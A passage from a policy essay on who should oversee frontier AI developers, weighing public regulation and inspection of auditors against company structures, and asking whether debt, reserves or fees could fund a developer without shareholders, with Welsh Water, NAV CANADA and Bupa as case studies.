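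The companies still have a fair point about legal certainty. The Justice Department can review a proposed arrangement and say that it has no present intention to sue, but that doesn't stop private parties from suing. On 21 September Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. A law limits damages against some research ventures and standards organisations that notify the government of their plans, but Holland & Knight considers that protection only partial for agreements on the pace of AI development.

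FINRA's history offers a way around this difficulty. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix brokers' commissions, which the Sherman Act would normally forbid, because Congress had given the SEC direct power to supervise those rates. The SEC could overrule the brokers if they abused the arrangement. Hassabis's original plan, with a federal overseer and tests required by law, might have supported a similar defence if Congress had passed it. Without government oversight, SAFA's members would have to defend an agreement to slow down under the ordinary antitrust rules for competitors.

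## The case for relying on public law instead of company structure

The fourth view is that no company can write a constitution strong enough to withstand the pressure of the profits that AI may bring. Its supporters want the law to set developers' duties, and they want inspectors whom the developers cannot dismiss. Some want governments to build advanced AI themselves.

### What Toner and McCauley learned at OpenAI

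Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the best-known supporters of this view, had already tried relying on company structure. As members of OpenAI's nonprofit board, they voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. In a May 2024 article for *The Economist*, quoted by TIME, they praised companies' genuine efforts to develop AI responsibly but warned that "without external oversight, this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable", especially when the profits are immense.

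OpenAI's board owed shareholders nothing and could dismiss the chief executive, so it had more formal power than most boards. But in an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, the former director said that she found out about ChatGPT's release on Twitter and that the directors did not get the information they needed to do their job. Toner wants companies to disclose what they do, how they make decisions and which risks they see, and to let independent auditors test those claims. An auditor with a legal right to see documents depends less on what a chief executive chooses to share.

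OpenAI's later board denied the two women's accusations against Altman, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. The women's argument for regulation does not depend much on who was right. In November 2026 Toner told The Verge's podcast that she would vote the same way again, but she added that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future rest on one person being trustworthy, as Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reported.

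Competition strengthens her case. In a September radio interview, WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she described the leading developers as locked in a race and doubted that the public could trust a company with "a competitor breathing down their neck" to weigh the risks as the public would. A constitution binds only the company that adopts it. If a law made every developer submit a new model for thirty days of testing, none would fall behind the others by obeying. Developers would also not need to make an agreement among themselves that might break antitrust law. A developer that sold only abroad could still use the thirty days to catch up.

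Toner is not asking for the strictest possible rules. She told The Verge that when some people in AI safety call certain capabilities too dangerous to spread, they underestimate how well society adapts. She pointed out that hundreds of thousands of Americans have the training to make biological weapons, yet there have been few attacks, partly because the materials are hard to get.

### How staff and suppliers gain power without votes

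*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains why a carefully written company charter might fail. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about companies with many small shareholders. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder offers $110 because it plans to scrap an expensive safety programme. A shareholder with a thousand of the company's billion shares would gain $10,000 by selling, and her refusal would almost certainly not stop the takeover, so she may sell even if she cares about safety. Directors who foresee this may scrap the programme themselves to keep bidders away.

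OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards against shareholders of this kind. *Amoral Drift* argues that they may have solved the wrong problem, because the greater pressure came from those who supplied what the companies could not do without. A young AI developer needs scarce researchers and enormous computing power but has little cash, and banks rarely lend to start-ups. It therefore pays partly with shares or rights to future profit. The chapter calls the recipients "superstakeholders". Like shareholders, they gain if the company takes profitable risks, but they can also stop its work by leaving or by cutting off its computing power.

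OpenAI's valuation had risen from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, which made the staff's holdings far more valuable. When the board dismissed Altman, outside investors began to back out of a plan to buy some of those holdings, giving the staff a strong financial reason to want him back. Microsoft had promised them all jobs. It also ran the servers, and Altman once said OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without them. OpenAI's charter recorded none of the power that the staff and Microsoft held. Two days after the dismissal, a journalist quoted by Fortune (2023) wrote that OpenAI had handed Microsoft control "even if that control wasn't codified in any formal governance mechanism".

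The chapter considers some private remedies. A developer could give staff fewer shares after a safety failure, but somebody would have to measure safety, and a researcher whose shares vest in three years has little to lose from a danger that appears after fifteen years. The developer could also sell bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or cheap debt that converts into shares if it abandons them. Either would raise cash to pay staff and suppliers, but few investors would buy them. The chapter concludes that citizens who think AI seriously threatens society should not leave the problem to "private ordering", meaning contracts and company constitutions.

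This account is plausible, but the chapter acknowledges that it is speculating about what happened inside OpenAI, and one crisis cannot show that every private structure will fail. The mechanism also relies on shares, so it is an awkward argument against companies without them. By the chapter's reasoning, salaried staff and suppliers who are owed money prefer a stable company to a risky one. A developer without shares might therefore drift less, though it would depend just as much on its cloud provider.

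### An inspector for the auditors

Before 2002 American accountants largely policed themselves, and the big audit firms reviewed each other's work. Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while Enron was paying it more for other services than for the audit. Deloitte, another big firm, had just given Andersen a favourable review. After a second huge fraud emerged at the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 and replaced most of this self-policing with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

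The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation with no shareholders, like Welsh Water and NAV CANADA, but it has no members to elect its board. The SEC appoints all five directors, exactly two of whom must be current or former certified public accountants. The SEC also approves the budget and the rules, and since a 2010 Supreme Court decision it has been able to dismiss the directors at will. Listed companies pay most of the costs through a compulsory levy proportional to their market value.

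Each company chooses its own auditor, and the PCAOB checks a sample of the auditors' work. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. It can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. It publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the companies audited, but publishes criticism of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix the problem within a year.

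A similar body could oversee AI evaluators. If a law imposed a 0.1% levy on the revenue of developers that together take in $150 billion a year, it would raise $150 million annually. A developer with a fifth of that revenue would pay $30 million whether its last evaluation was good or bad. Inspectors could repeat some tests and check whether the evaluators had enough time and access. Their job would be harder than that of the PCAOB's inspectors, who can judge an audit against detailed standards. Toner told her radio interviewer that there is no settled science for developing AI safely and that the companies are improvising.

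The PCAOB's history shows that a compulsory levy does not remove every pressure on a regulator. Between 2015 and 2017, the audit firm KPMG recruited PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to check. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating on staff training exams.

More recently the threat has come from the government. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan for procedural reasons. The PCAOB's chair resigned that July at the request of the SEC's chairman. The SEC then cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by about 9%, and in January 2026 it appointed a new chair and three other new directors. The PCAOB survived, but these events show that a regulator can weaken an inspector as well as protect it from the industry.

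### What governments now require

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. From 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to audit the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An auditor may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, or evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the subject of that audit at the developer in the previous twelve months. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher rank for auditors who can demonstrate expertise in AI risk. Auditors with this rank must report their sources of funding each year.

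Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, and a developer that wants one chooses the auditor. The audit report must describe any deficiencies and how to remedy them, but a bad report does not by itself stop a release. The main consequence would come in a lawsuit over harm from a model, where the fact that the developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer that expects a bad report has some reason not to order an audit, since the victim's lawyers might obtain the report. Auditors face firmer discipline, because California can remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general.

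SB 813's protection for developers weakened as the bill moved through the legislature. The version in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) would have given developers immunity from civil claims if a private body had certified the model. That would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to developers, so the weaker protection in the final law seems wiser.

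California may go further. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to open the auditor register during 2027, well before registration becomes compulsory. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing approved auditors inside frontier developers and on a "kill switch" for their models. The state already requires operators of chatbots that act as companions to children to undergo independent child-safety audits, under SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*).

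Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have independent audits from 2028, so they will not be able to avoid bad findings by choosing not to be audited. The developers will presumably still hire the auditors, as listed companies do, but there will be no equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect them. The law also doesn't require developers to pass the audit, so a bad report would matter mainly if it led the state to investigate or customers to leave.

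The White House accord of 29 September calls for audits but does not legally require them. The six signatories agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement sets no common testing method and provides for no government-appointed auditor. Each company can therefore choose its own method and auditor. A bad report goes to the board committee, which is supposed to have the problems fixed. The four commitments do not include publishing the report. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign.

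On 3 December the signatories added some dates. Besides hiring the auditor, they agreed to form the internal team by the end of the month and announce how they would set up their controls, CNA (2026) reported. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage that allows for these steps to be made law later, which may prove to be the accord's most useful feature.

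OpenAI had already appointed four outside assessors in November and presented this as fulfilling the accord. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI could approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they spoke to. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in Mowshowitz's newsletter, gives a more favourable account of the assessors and some of their terms. One assessor, Apollo Research, will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. This protection is valuable, but OpenAI agreed to it voluntarily and gave each assessor different terms. A law could give every assessor the same rights at every developer.

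### A voice for the people affected

The government also has a claim to set the rules because it represents the whole public. People who own no stock in Anthropic cannot sue over its mission, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that stockholders, who can sue its trustees, probably would not sue them for allowing the release of a profitable but unsafe model.

Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME in 2024 that Anthropic seemed to have done a good job on its structure. But he called such structures "extremely illegitimate" as a way to govern artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. A better-designed trust would not answer this objection if the people at risk had no say in it. They can at least vote for the legislators who write the law, although only where they are eligible to vote, so a patient in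 Brazil could not vote for legislators in Illinois.

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, would rely more on existing law. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), she objects that AI companies are making "a ploy for regulatory capture" when current law could hold them liable. Lawsuits let injured people act without waiting for an agency. But if criminals used a model to attack a hospital, a patient suing the developer would have to show that the model made a difference, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Compulsory audits could make such a claim easier to prove, so liability and inspection may work better together.

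### Laboratories that governments own

Public ownership would go further than inspection. In *Build AI by the People, for the People* (2023), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued for a "public option", meaning AI models that the government builds and offers alongside commercial ones. Switzerland has done something similar on a small scale. In September 2025, two of its public universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose training data and methods are open to inspection. Apertus was much less capable than the best models of its time. A public model also does not stop private companies from releasing dangerous ones.

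Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) proposed a *Multinational AGI Consortium*, a joint laboratory of many countries that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. This would end the race and remove the pressure that Toner describes, but the United States and China would have to close or hand over their leading projects. If the laboratory made a serious mistake, no rival would have the skills to notice it.

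Supporters of an international laboratory often point to CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. It has no shareholders. Its members are governments, which pay according to national income but have one vote each. But CERN spends less than $2 billion a year, while Anthropic's stock-market listing and private placement raised more than fifty times as much. Governments could afford to match that, but they have never spent so much on a shared laboratory.

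### Can governments do the job?

Critics of this view reply that governments can fail too. Companies can hire a regulator's staff, as KPMG did, and politicians can cut its budget. The industry can also spend money on elections, as it did in the 2026 midterms to try to defeat candidates who talked about regulating AI, though Toner said the day after the vote that this had not worked very well.

Governments may also decline to act. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) recounts that in June President Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release, then in September endorsed what he called corporate "self-policing". SB 813's sponsor, Jerry McNerney, said in a California State Senate press release that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. State legislatures have been readier to act. The California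 Assembly passed his bill by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, but developers are free to ignore it.

When the law does impose a duty, a company might do no more than the law requires. The attorneys general had required OpenAI's Foundation to appoint a second director who was not on the company's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI Report Card (2026), a critics' website, notes that the other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards. The appointment met the attorneys general's condition, but a stricter condition would probably have achieved more.

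Supporters of public law can accept much of this and still prefer public law, because voters can strengthen a weak regulator at the next election but cannot vote to strengthen a company's charter. A legislature can easily order audits, but that will not produce people who know how to find a model's hidden abilities. California plans to approve outside organisations for this work, and an evaluator without shareholders would be a natural candidate. It would need far less capital than a developer, and a law could give it what it cannot secure by contract: access to every frontier model, income from a levy, and directors whom the developers did not choose.

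The same view gives much less support to the case for a developer without shares. If the law required every developer to pass strict tests, it would restrain companies with or without shareholders, and there would be less need to change who owns them. If the law were weak, a developer that gave up shares would still have to compete with rivals that could raise money by selling them.

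## Can debt, fees and reserves replace share capital?

A company that sells shares gets money it never has to pay back. If a product fails, the shareholders lose what they put in and the company can carry on. If the product takes eight years to earn anything, the shareholders have to wait for a return. A lender expects interest every few months and repayment of the loan on a fixed date, and can force the company into insolvency if it misses a payment.

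A company without shares needs something else to absorb its losses. It can build up reserves in good years and spend them in bad ones, or raise its charges after a loss if its customers cannot switch to another supplier. A government can guarantee its debts, as the British state did for the railway company Network Rail, and donors can give it money.

### Welsh Water's purchase with borrowed money

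In the late 1990s Welsh Water belonged to Hyder, a listed company whose market value fell from £1.5 billion in June 1998 to £350 million in February 2000. A US-owned electricity company then took over Hyder for its power business and did not want Welsh Water. Two founders had set up Glas Cymru, a company limited by guarantee with no shareholders, in 2000 to buy Welsh Water and own all its shares. It financed the purchase in May 2001 with a £1.9 billion bond issue, thought to be the largest sterling bond sold by a company without government backing at that time, according to Welsh Water's *Glas Cymru*.

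Glas Cymru began with debt equal to 93% of the value of its assets, a ratio known as gearing. If a company's assets fall in value from 100 to 85, a debt of 93 leaves it owing 8 more than it owns, while a debt of 60 leaves it with a cushion of 25. In a company with shareholders, their money provides this cushion. Glas Cymru has no shareholders, so it had to find a cushion elsewhere.

Part of Glas Cymru's financial cushion came from buying Welsh Water's network for 95% of the value set by the regulator, Ofwat. Metcalfe reported at the time, in *Water takes on a new liquidity*, that the rating agency Standard & Poor's also counted unused borrowing capacity, cash reserves and money raised in advance for construction.

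The rest came from surpluses. Ofwat sets water companies' prices to cover a normal cost of finance, which includes a return for shareholders. Glas Cymru had only interest to pay, so it could keep the difference. For example, if Ofwat had allowed a return of 6% on assets of £2 billion and the company had paid 5% on debt of £1.86 billion, it would have kept £27 million a year. Welsh Water says it put most of its savings on finance into reserves, and gearing fell to about 60%. It also returned about £440 million to customers through lower bills, money it could have added to its reserves.

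The company has needed that cushion recently. It lost £176 million after tax in the year to March 2025 and £49 million in the following year, excluding changes in the market value of its financial contracts (Mitchell, 2026, *Welsh Water reports significant delivery challenges*). The first loss alone would have more than used up the 2001 margin of roughly £140 million. Gearing nevertheless stayed at 61–62%, and Ofwat's new price controls helped revenue rise by 28% in the second year. Investors still lent the company £450 million in September 2025, although its credit ratings were a notch below their earlier level, which had been the strongest in the industry (Water Briefing, 2025).

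Having shareholders does not guarantee a larger cushion. Thames Water has them, and its gearing reached 86% in March 2026 (Thames Water, *Annual Results for the year to 31 March 2026*, 2026). But shareholders can rebuild a cushion quickly if they are willing. Affinity Water, another English company, cut its gearing from 77.5% to 69.1% in one year with the help of £150 million of new share capital (Mitchell, *Affinity's capex on track*, 2026). Welsh Water would have had to build up that sum from its customers' bills.

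### What the bondholders got instead of votes

Glas Cymru has no shareholders to absorb losses before its lenders do, so the lenders asked for unusually strong covenants, which are promises a borrower makes as a condition of a loan. The covenants restrict the company to its water and sewerage business and limit what it may buy or sell. If it breaks a covenant, it is in default and the bondholders take control. All debt repayments then stop for up to 18 months to give the bondholders time to find a buyer. Euromoney's *Funding flows well for Glas Cymru* adds that the bonds' designers wanted investors to be able to dismiss incompetent managers well before a default.

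The members of Glas Cymru elect its directors, but in a crisis the bondholders could have more power than the members. This arrangement worked reasonably well because both groups wanted much the same thing. Lenders to a water company want it to stick to water, keep its costs down and avoid unnecessary risks, and so do most of its customers.

Glas Cymru's structure had critics from the start. Standard & Poor's analyst Antony Flintoff asked who would have "a vested interest to make this work" over time, and Northumbrian Water argued that managers without shareholders would have less reason to be efficient. Philip Fletcher, who ran Ofwat, pointed out that other water companies could offer lenders the same protections without changing their owners. Sutton & East Surrey Water, a small company, soon did so, raising its gearing to 75% while keeping its shareholders. Much of what reassured Glas Cymru's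 lenders therefore didn't require giving up shareholders, and no other large water company in England and Wales has done so.

### How NAV CANADA paid for the pandemic

NAV CANADA has very little equity to absorb losses. Its accounts for November 2025 show equity (its assets minus its debts) of C$28 million, compared with annual revenue of about C$1.9 billion. It may not set its charges for profit, so it aims to break even every year. It records any surplus in a "rate stabilization account" and returns the money later through lower charges, and it records any shortfall and recovers it through higher charges.

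The pandemic tested this arrangement severely. In the year to August 2021, traffic was 55.7% below its level of two years earlier, and revenue had fallen from C$1,437 million to C$870 million. Operating costs were still C$1,278 million. NAV CANADA could not shrink along with the airlines because it has to cover all of Canada's airspace even if 80% of flights disappear, as it told members of Parliament in testimony published on openparliament.ca.

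NAV CANADA's *Management's Discussion and Analysis* (2021) reports that the company raised its basic charges by an average of 29.5% in September 2020 and let airlines spread the extra cost over the five years from 2022. It needed the increase partly so that it could borrow, because lenders wanted a minimum level of revenue. In December its bondholders agreed to relax some covenants for three financial years, and in February 2021 it borrowed C$500 million at interest rates below 1%. The government contributed C$114 million in wage subsidies that year, through a scheme open to employers generally. The company also cut about 650 people, or 12.7% of its workforce, including trainees in operational jobs, whose loss probably worsened the later shortage of controllers.

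Between the start of the pandemic and August 2021, NAV CANADA added C$1.1 billion to its long-term debt (NAV CANADA, 2021). The stabilization account went from a C$93 million balance in customers' favour to a C$656 million shortfall. An ordinary company with so little equity would have been insolvent on paper. But the law allowed NAV CANADA to recover the shortfall from later flights, so it could count the shortfall as money its customers owed.

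The airline WestJet appealed against the higher charges and lost. It complained that a monopoly could raise its prices unilaterally, as Western Aviation News reported. Lenders trusted NAV CANADA because it had that power. The shortfall had fallen to C$60 million by August 2025, according to NAV CANADA (2025), but was back up to C$98 million by May 2026. The charges proposed for September 2026 still included a temporary part for pandemic losses, according to Inside Logistics' *NAV CANADA proposes increase to service charges*. Airlines and their passengers have in effect covered losses that shareholders would normally absorb, without having chosen to.

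### What the two companies had that an AI developer lacks

Welsh Water and NAV CANADA are monopolies. If an AI developer lost half its business and then raised its prices by 29.5%, most of its remaining customers could move to a competitor, and lenders would know this before they lent.

Demand for water also hardly changes from year to year. William Cumming of Citibank, who helped to arrange Glas Cymru's bonds, told Metcalfe that such a stable industry needs a much smaller equity buffer than others. Air traffic is less steady, but it recovered after the pandemic, and every aircraft in Canadian airspace still needed the same air traffic control provider. Demand for AI has grown much faster than demand for either, but that growth does not guarantee that a developer can repay its lenders, because one whose sales triple this year could lose many of them next year if a rival releases a better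 model.

The third difference is how long the assets last. Reservoirs and water mains serve several generations of customers, so the company can borrow for decades. AI chips wear out or become outdated within a few years. In 2025, Amazon assumed for accounting purposes that some of its servers would last five years, down from six, and Meta assumed five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued that year that two to three years was more realistic. An old chip may still run, but it earns less once newer ones can do the same work with less electricity.

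Both companies also bought systems that already worked, so neither had to finance an invention that might fail. Canadian taxpayers had paid for the radars and control towers, and Hyder's shareholders had lost more than £1 billion of market value before Glas Cymru's purchase. A company without shareholders could perhaps borrow to buy a mature AI developer in the same way, after the developer's shareholders had borne the risk, but only at a price the developer's earnings could support. Anthropic's shares were worth about $2 trillion on their first day of trading. At 8%, interest on a loan of that size would be $160 billion a year.

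### Bupa, a company without shareholders that has competitors

Bupa is a harder test because its customers can leave. It sells medical insurance and runs hospitals, dental practices and care homes in several countries. In the UK it competes with insurers that have shareholders, and it collects much more in premiums than they do. The actuarial firm Milliman puts the premiums of Bupa's UK insurer at £3.79 billion in 2025, compared with £2.01 billion for AXA's health insurer and £0.87 billion for Vitality's. The whole group had revenue of £18.2 billion that year, and Bupa (2026) reported £9.9 billion for the first half of 2026.

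Most of Bupa's capital is profit it has kept since 1947. Bupa's *Full Year Statement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) shows an accumulated reserve of £7.6 billion, nearly five times its borrowings of about £1.6 billion. Bupa also had an unused £900 million credit line. Insurers must hold enough capital to survive very bad years, and Bupa held 187% of the requirement, above its own target range of 140–170%.

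Some of Bupa's debt is designed to absorb losses in a crisis, as share capital does. In November 2025 it sold £400 million of Tier 2 notes, which pay 6.625% and fall due in 2045. If Bupa closes, noteholders are paid only after its senior creditors, and Bupa warned buyers that the authorities might use legal powers to make them bear losses earlier. This risk of loss is one reason such notes cost the issuer more than ordinary debt.

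Another £300 million of Bupa's notes are even closer to shares. They never have to be repaid and count as equity in Bupa's accounts. They are also "contingent convertible" notes, which normally turn into shares if the issuer's capital falls too low. Bupa's *Offering Memorandum* (2021) shows that the issuer was Bupa Finance plc, a subsidiary that has shares, unlike Bupa itself. A company without shareholders can thus raise money that absorbs losses, though in the worst case outsiders might end up owning part of one of its subsidiaries.

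Bupa is good evidence that the form can survive competition and grow very large, but much weaker evidence that the form could keep up with the leading AI developers, because Bupa grew slowly. After nearly eighty years, its reserve is worth roughly a tenth of what Anthropic raised in November. The reserve rose by £686 million in 2025, a good year, and at that rate Bupa would need about half a century to save $50 billion. Bupa's customers also pay their premiums before they claim, whereas an AI developer has to spend heavily before its first sale.

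### Which parts of AI development debt could pay for

OpenAI's plans are on a similar scale to Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. Both companies have large revenues, so not all of this money has to come from investors. But with bills this large, a few bad quarters could leave either company needing tens of billions of dollars.

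Suppose a developer without shares borrowed $50 billion at 8%. Interest would cost it $4 billion in the first year. If it spent the money on chips that last five years, it would also have to repay about $10 billion a year, bringing the first year's payments to $14 billion. A water company with the same loan, spent on pipes that last forty years, would repay $1.25 billion a year and owe $5.25 billion in the first. The developer would need far more income to service the same loan, and would have to buy new chips just as it finished paying for the old ones.

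Lenders finance AI on a large scale, mainly where they can rely on something other than a model's success. In October 2025 Meta arranged about $27 billion, most of it debt, for a data centre in Louisiana. Outside investors own most of the project, and Meta rents it. The lenders are relying on rent from one of the world's most profitable companies, which also promised to cover part of any fall in the site's value if it leaves early. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, borrowed $7.5 billion in 2024 against its chips and its customers' contracts. In February 2026 Google's parent, Alphabet, sold a 100-year bond. Its buyers were lending to a business with enormous advertising income, and today's chips will be obsolete long before the bond is due.

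A developer without shares could use some of these methods. If a group of hospitals signed a five-year contract for $2 billion of computing a year, the developer could borrow against those payments. The lender would still have to judge whether the developer could deliver the service, but not whether anyone would buy it.

| Spending | What a lender could rely on | Could debt pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
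| Buildings and power connections | Another tenant could use them | Mostly |
| Chips for customers under contract | The customers' payments | Largely, if the contracts last as long as the loan |
| Chips for the developer's own research | Resale value, which falls quickly | Partly |
| Training a new model | Sales of a model that may fail | Very little, unless other income covers the loan |
| Researchers' pay | Nothing the lender could sell | Very little, unless other income covers the loan |

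Training is the hardest to finance because a failed model leaves nothing to sell. By then the developer has paid for the electricity and researchers and used up some of the chips' useful life. Even companies that mainly build data centres have needed shareholders. In February 2026 the software company Oracle, which supplies computing to OpenAI, said it would raise $45–50 billion during the year for new capacity. It planned to get about half of this from shares and share-linked securities to protect its credit rating. A new AI developer, without Oracle's decades of profits, is unlikely to be able to rely on debt alone.

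Gifts and grants could pay for the risky part, though nobody has given an AI developer anything like $50 billion. A government could guarantee the loans, which would lower the interest rate. But taxpayers would then bear the loss if the model failed, and they would reasonably want a say in what the developer built.

The developer could also sell notes that paid investors a share of its revenue, and nothing if it had none. A distribution ban need not prevent this, because the investors would be outside creditors with no seat on the board. Such notes would solve much of the financing problem but bring back some of the commercial pressure that the developer gave up shares to avoid. An investor who receives 5% of revenue wants the next model on sale as soon as a shareholder would, and can press for it when the developer needs to sell more notes.

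### How creditors and suppliers could hurry a release

Suppose two developers finish similar models in the same week, and both boards want three more months of testing. One developer raised its money by selling shares, and the other has the $50 billion loan. Both lose three months of sales. The first may also see its share price fall, but it owes its shareholders nothing that quarter. The second owes $1 billion in interest and perhaps $2.5 billion in repayments. A company that gave up shareholders to escape commercial pressure could therefore face more of it, because loan payments are due on fixed dates.

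Rivals' spending makes the delay more expensive. If a competitor with $100 billion to spend releases a better model every six months, the developer may have only six months to charge the highest price for a new model. Three months of extra testing would use up half that time. The developer could spend more to stay ahead for longer, but it would have to borrow more, which would make the next delay even more expensive.

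A covenant can have the same effect even if the company never misses a payment. Suppose the loan requires the developer to keep at least $5 billion in cash. The developer has $7 billion and will lose $1 billion a month until the new model goes on sale. After three months of testing, it would have $4 billion and be in default. The directors might release the model after two months to avoid this, without any lender asking them to.

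NAV CANADA's bondholders relaxed their covenants when traffic collapsed, but they could be confident that flights would return and that airlines would have to pay. An AI developer's lenders might do the same, but with less reason for confidence they might instead ask for a higher interest rate, a seat at board meetings or a new chief executive. The developer would do better to agree on terms for a pause before it borrows. For example, the loan agreement could suspend the cash requirement for six months if the developer's safety committee orders a pause. Lenders would probably charge extra interest for that promise, and the amount would be a fairly good measure of what the pause might cost them.

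A cloud supplier can be harder to resist than a lender because it can slow the developer's work. Suppose one company provides 80% of a developer's computing, and the developer must pay for it whether or not it is used. If the developer delays a model and falls behind on payments, the supplier can offer more time in return for early access to the model or the right to sell it. It could also give the next delivery of chips to another customer.

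Glas Cymru made its suppliers compete. It began by putting the running of Welsh Water's network out to tender, gave that work to United Utilities and the billing to Thames Water on four-year contracts, and kept about 150 staff to check on them. An AI developer could similarly split its computing between suppliers. However, few companies can provide enough chips to train a leading model, several of them build competing models, and moving a large system to another type of chip takes time. A developer of smaller models would have many more suppliers to choose from and much less to borrow, so its board would be freer to wait.

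### The smaller budget of an evaluation body

A shared evaluation body would need much less money than a developer, and it would know most of its costs in advance. In the earlier example, a test for biological attacks costs $20 million a year, so a body that maintained ten such tests would need $200 million a year. If five developers split this equally, each would pay $40 million a year, or about 0.04% of what Anthropic raised in November.

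Suppose the body also borrowed $100 million at 8% to pay for its initial offices, secure computers and software. It would pay $8 million a year in interest, and repaying the loan over five years would add $20 million a year. Five-year membership contracts could cover both, and a bank could lend against them much as it would lend against a lease. The body would not need to invent a product or outspend a rival. If it improved a test too slowly, it would be less useful, but someone else's better test would not bankrupt it.

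The body's main financial risk would be losing a member. If one of the five stopped paying, the body would lose $40 million a year, and raising the others' fees by a quarter to make up the loss would give them a reason to leave too. Before it began work, the body could collect a year's costs as a reserve, at another $40 million per member, which would cover the missing fees for five years. A reserve would not stop members from trying to use their payments to influence the results, but it would let the body publish a result that made one of them leave and still cover its costs.

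## Do members hold the board to account?

A reserve helps a board that is willing to publish a bad result. Members are supposed to replace a timid or incompetent board, but they have much weaker reasons to do so than shareholders have.

Suppose an investment fund owns 2% of a company worth £5 billion, and better managers would raise the company's value by a tenth. The fund would gain £10 million, so it can afford analysts and lawyers to press for the change. Now suppose better managers would save Welsh Water £50 million a year, or about £38 for each of its roughly 1.3 million customers. A member who spent their evenings for a year trying to replace the directors would gain the same £38 as a neighbour who did nothing.

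A member also cannot sell in protest. One who resigns only rids the directors of a critic.

Shareholders use their votes less than this comparison suggests. First Economics' *Network Rail's Governance* (2011), a consultants' paper for Britain's transport department and rail regulator, notes that shareholders in listed companies rarely vote down the directors a board proposes. They have more influence through private conversations with the board, and directors listen partly because shareholders could sell their shares.

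### Organised groups and private individuals

The groups that fill NAV CANADA's board seats partly overcome this problem, because they have money or jobs at stake and already employ people who can read the company's accounts. An airline has a self-interested reason to monitor the board, but it will focus mostly on whatever affects airlines.

Welsh Water's parent, Glas Cymru, relies instead on unpaid private individuals as members. The company's *Our Members* explains that membership is personal and members do not represent any group. This makes it hard for an interest group to take over the company, since no union or large customer has a block of votes.

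Britain's rail network company, Network Rail, used a similar arrangement for more than a decade. According to First Economics, the arrangement's designers tried to stop members from forming factions that could take control. But members who cannot form factions will also struggle to organise against bad directors. If 60 members each have doubts about the chief executive but meet only a few times a year and have no staff, each may assume that the others are content.

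### How Glas Cymru chooses its members

The board still appoints Glas Cymru's members, much as it did in 2003, but a panel made up mostly of outsiders now screens the candidates. Welsh Water's *Independent Membership Selection Panel* lists an independent chair (Sir Paul Silk), one non-executive director and two other independent people. The panel looks for people with suitable skills and tries to make the membership broadly reflect the company's customers and other interested groups.

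Three of the panel's four people are independent of the company, so the directors cannot easily fill the membership with friends. But the directors make the final decision, and one of them helps choose the candidates. According to *The Role of Non-Share Capital Corporations in Providing Essential Public Services*, the company's rules of about 2003 also let the board appoint up to 200 members if the existing ones did not represent the community adequately. If that limit still applies and 40 of the present 61 members turned against the board, the directors could in theory add enough new members to outvote them. The directors would need the panel's advice first, so the panel's independence is very important.

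Members meet at least twice a year, including the annual meeting, and can also attend two regional meetings. Welsh Water's *Become a member* says applicants need not be experts in the water industry and offers an induction programme to people new to governance. Members also vote on the company's pay policy, according to Welsh Water's *Board Committees*. These duties are reasonable for a volunteer, but they leave members dependent on the company for most of what they know about it.

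### Welsh Water's misleading figures

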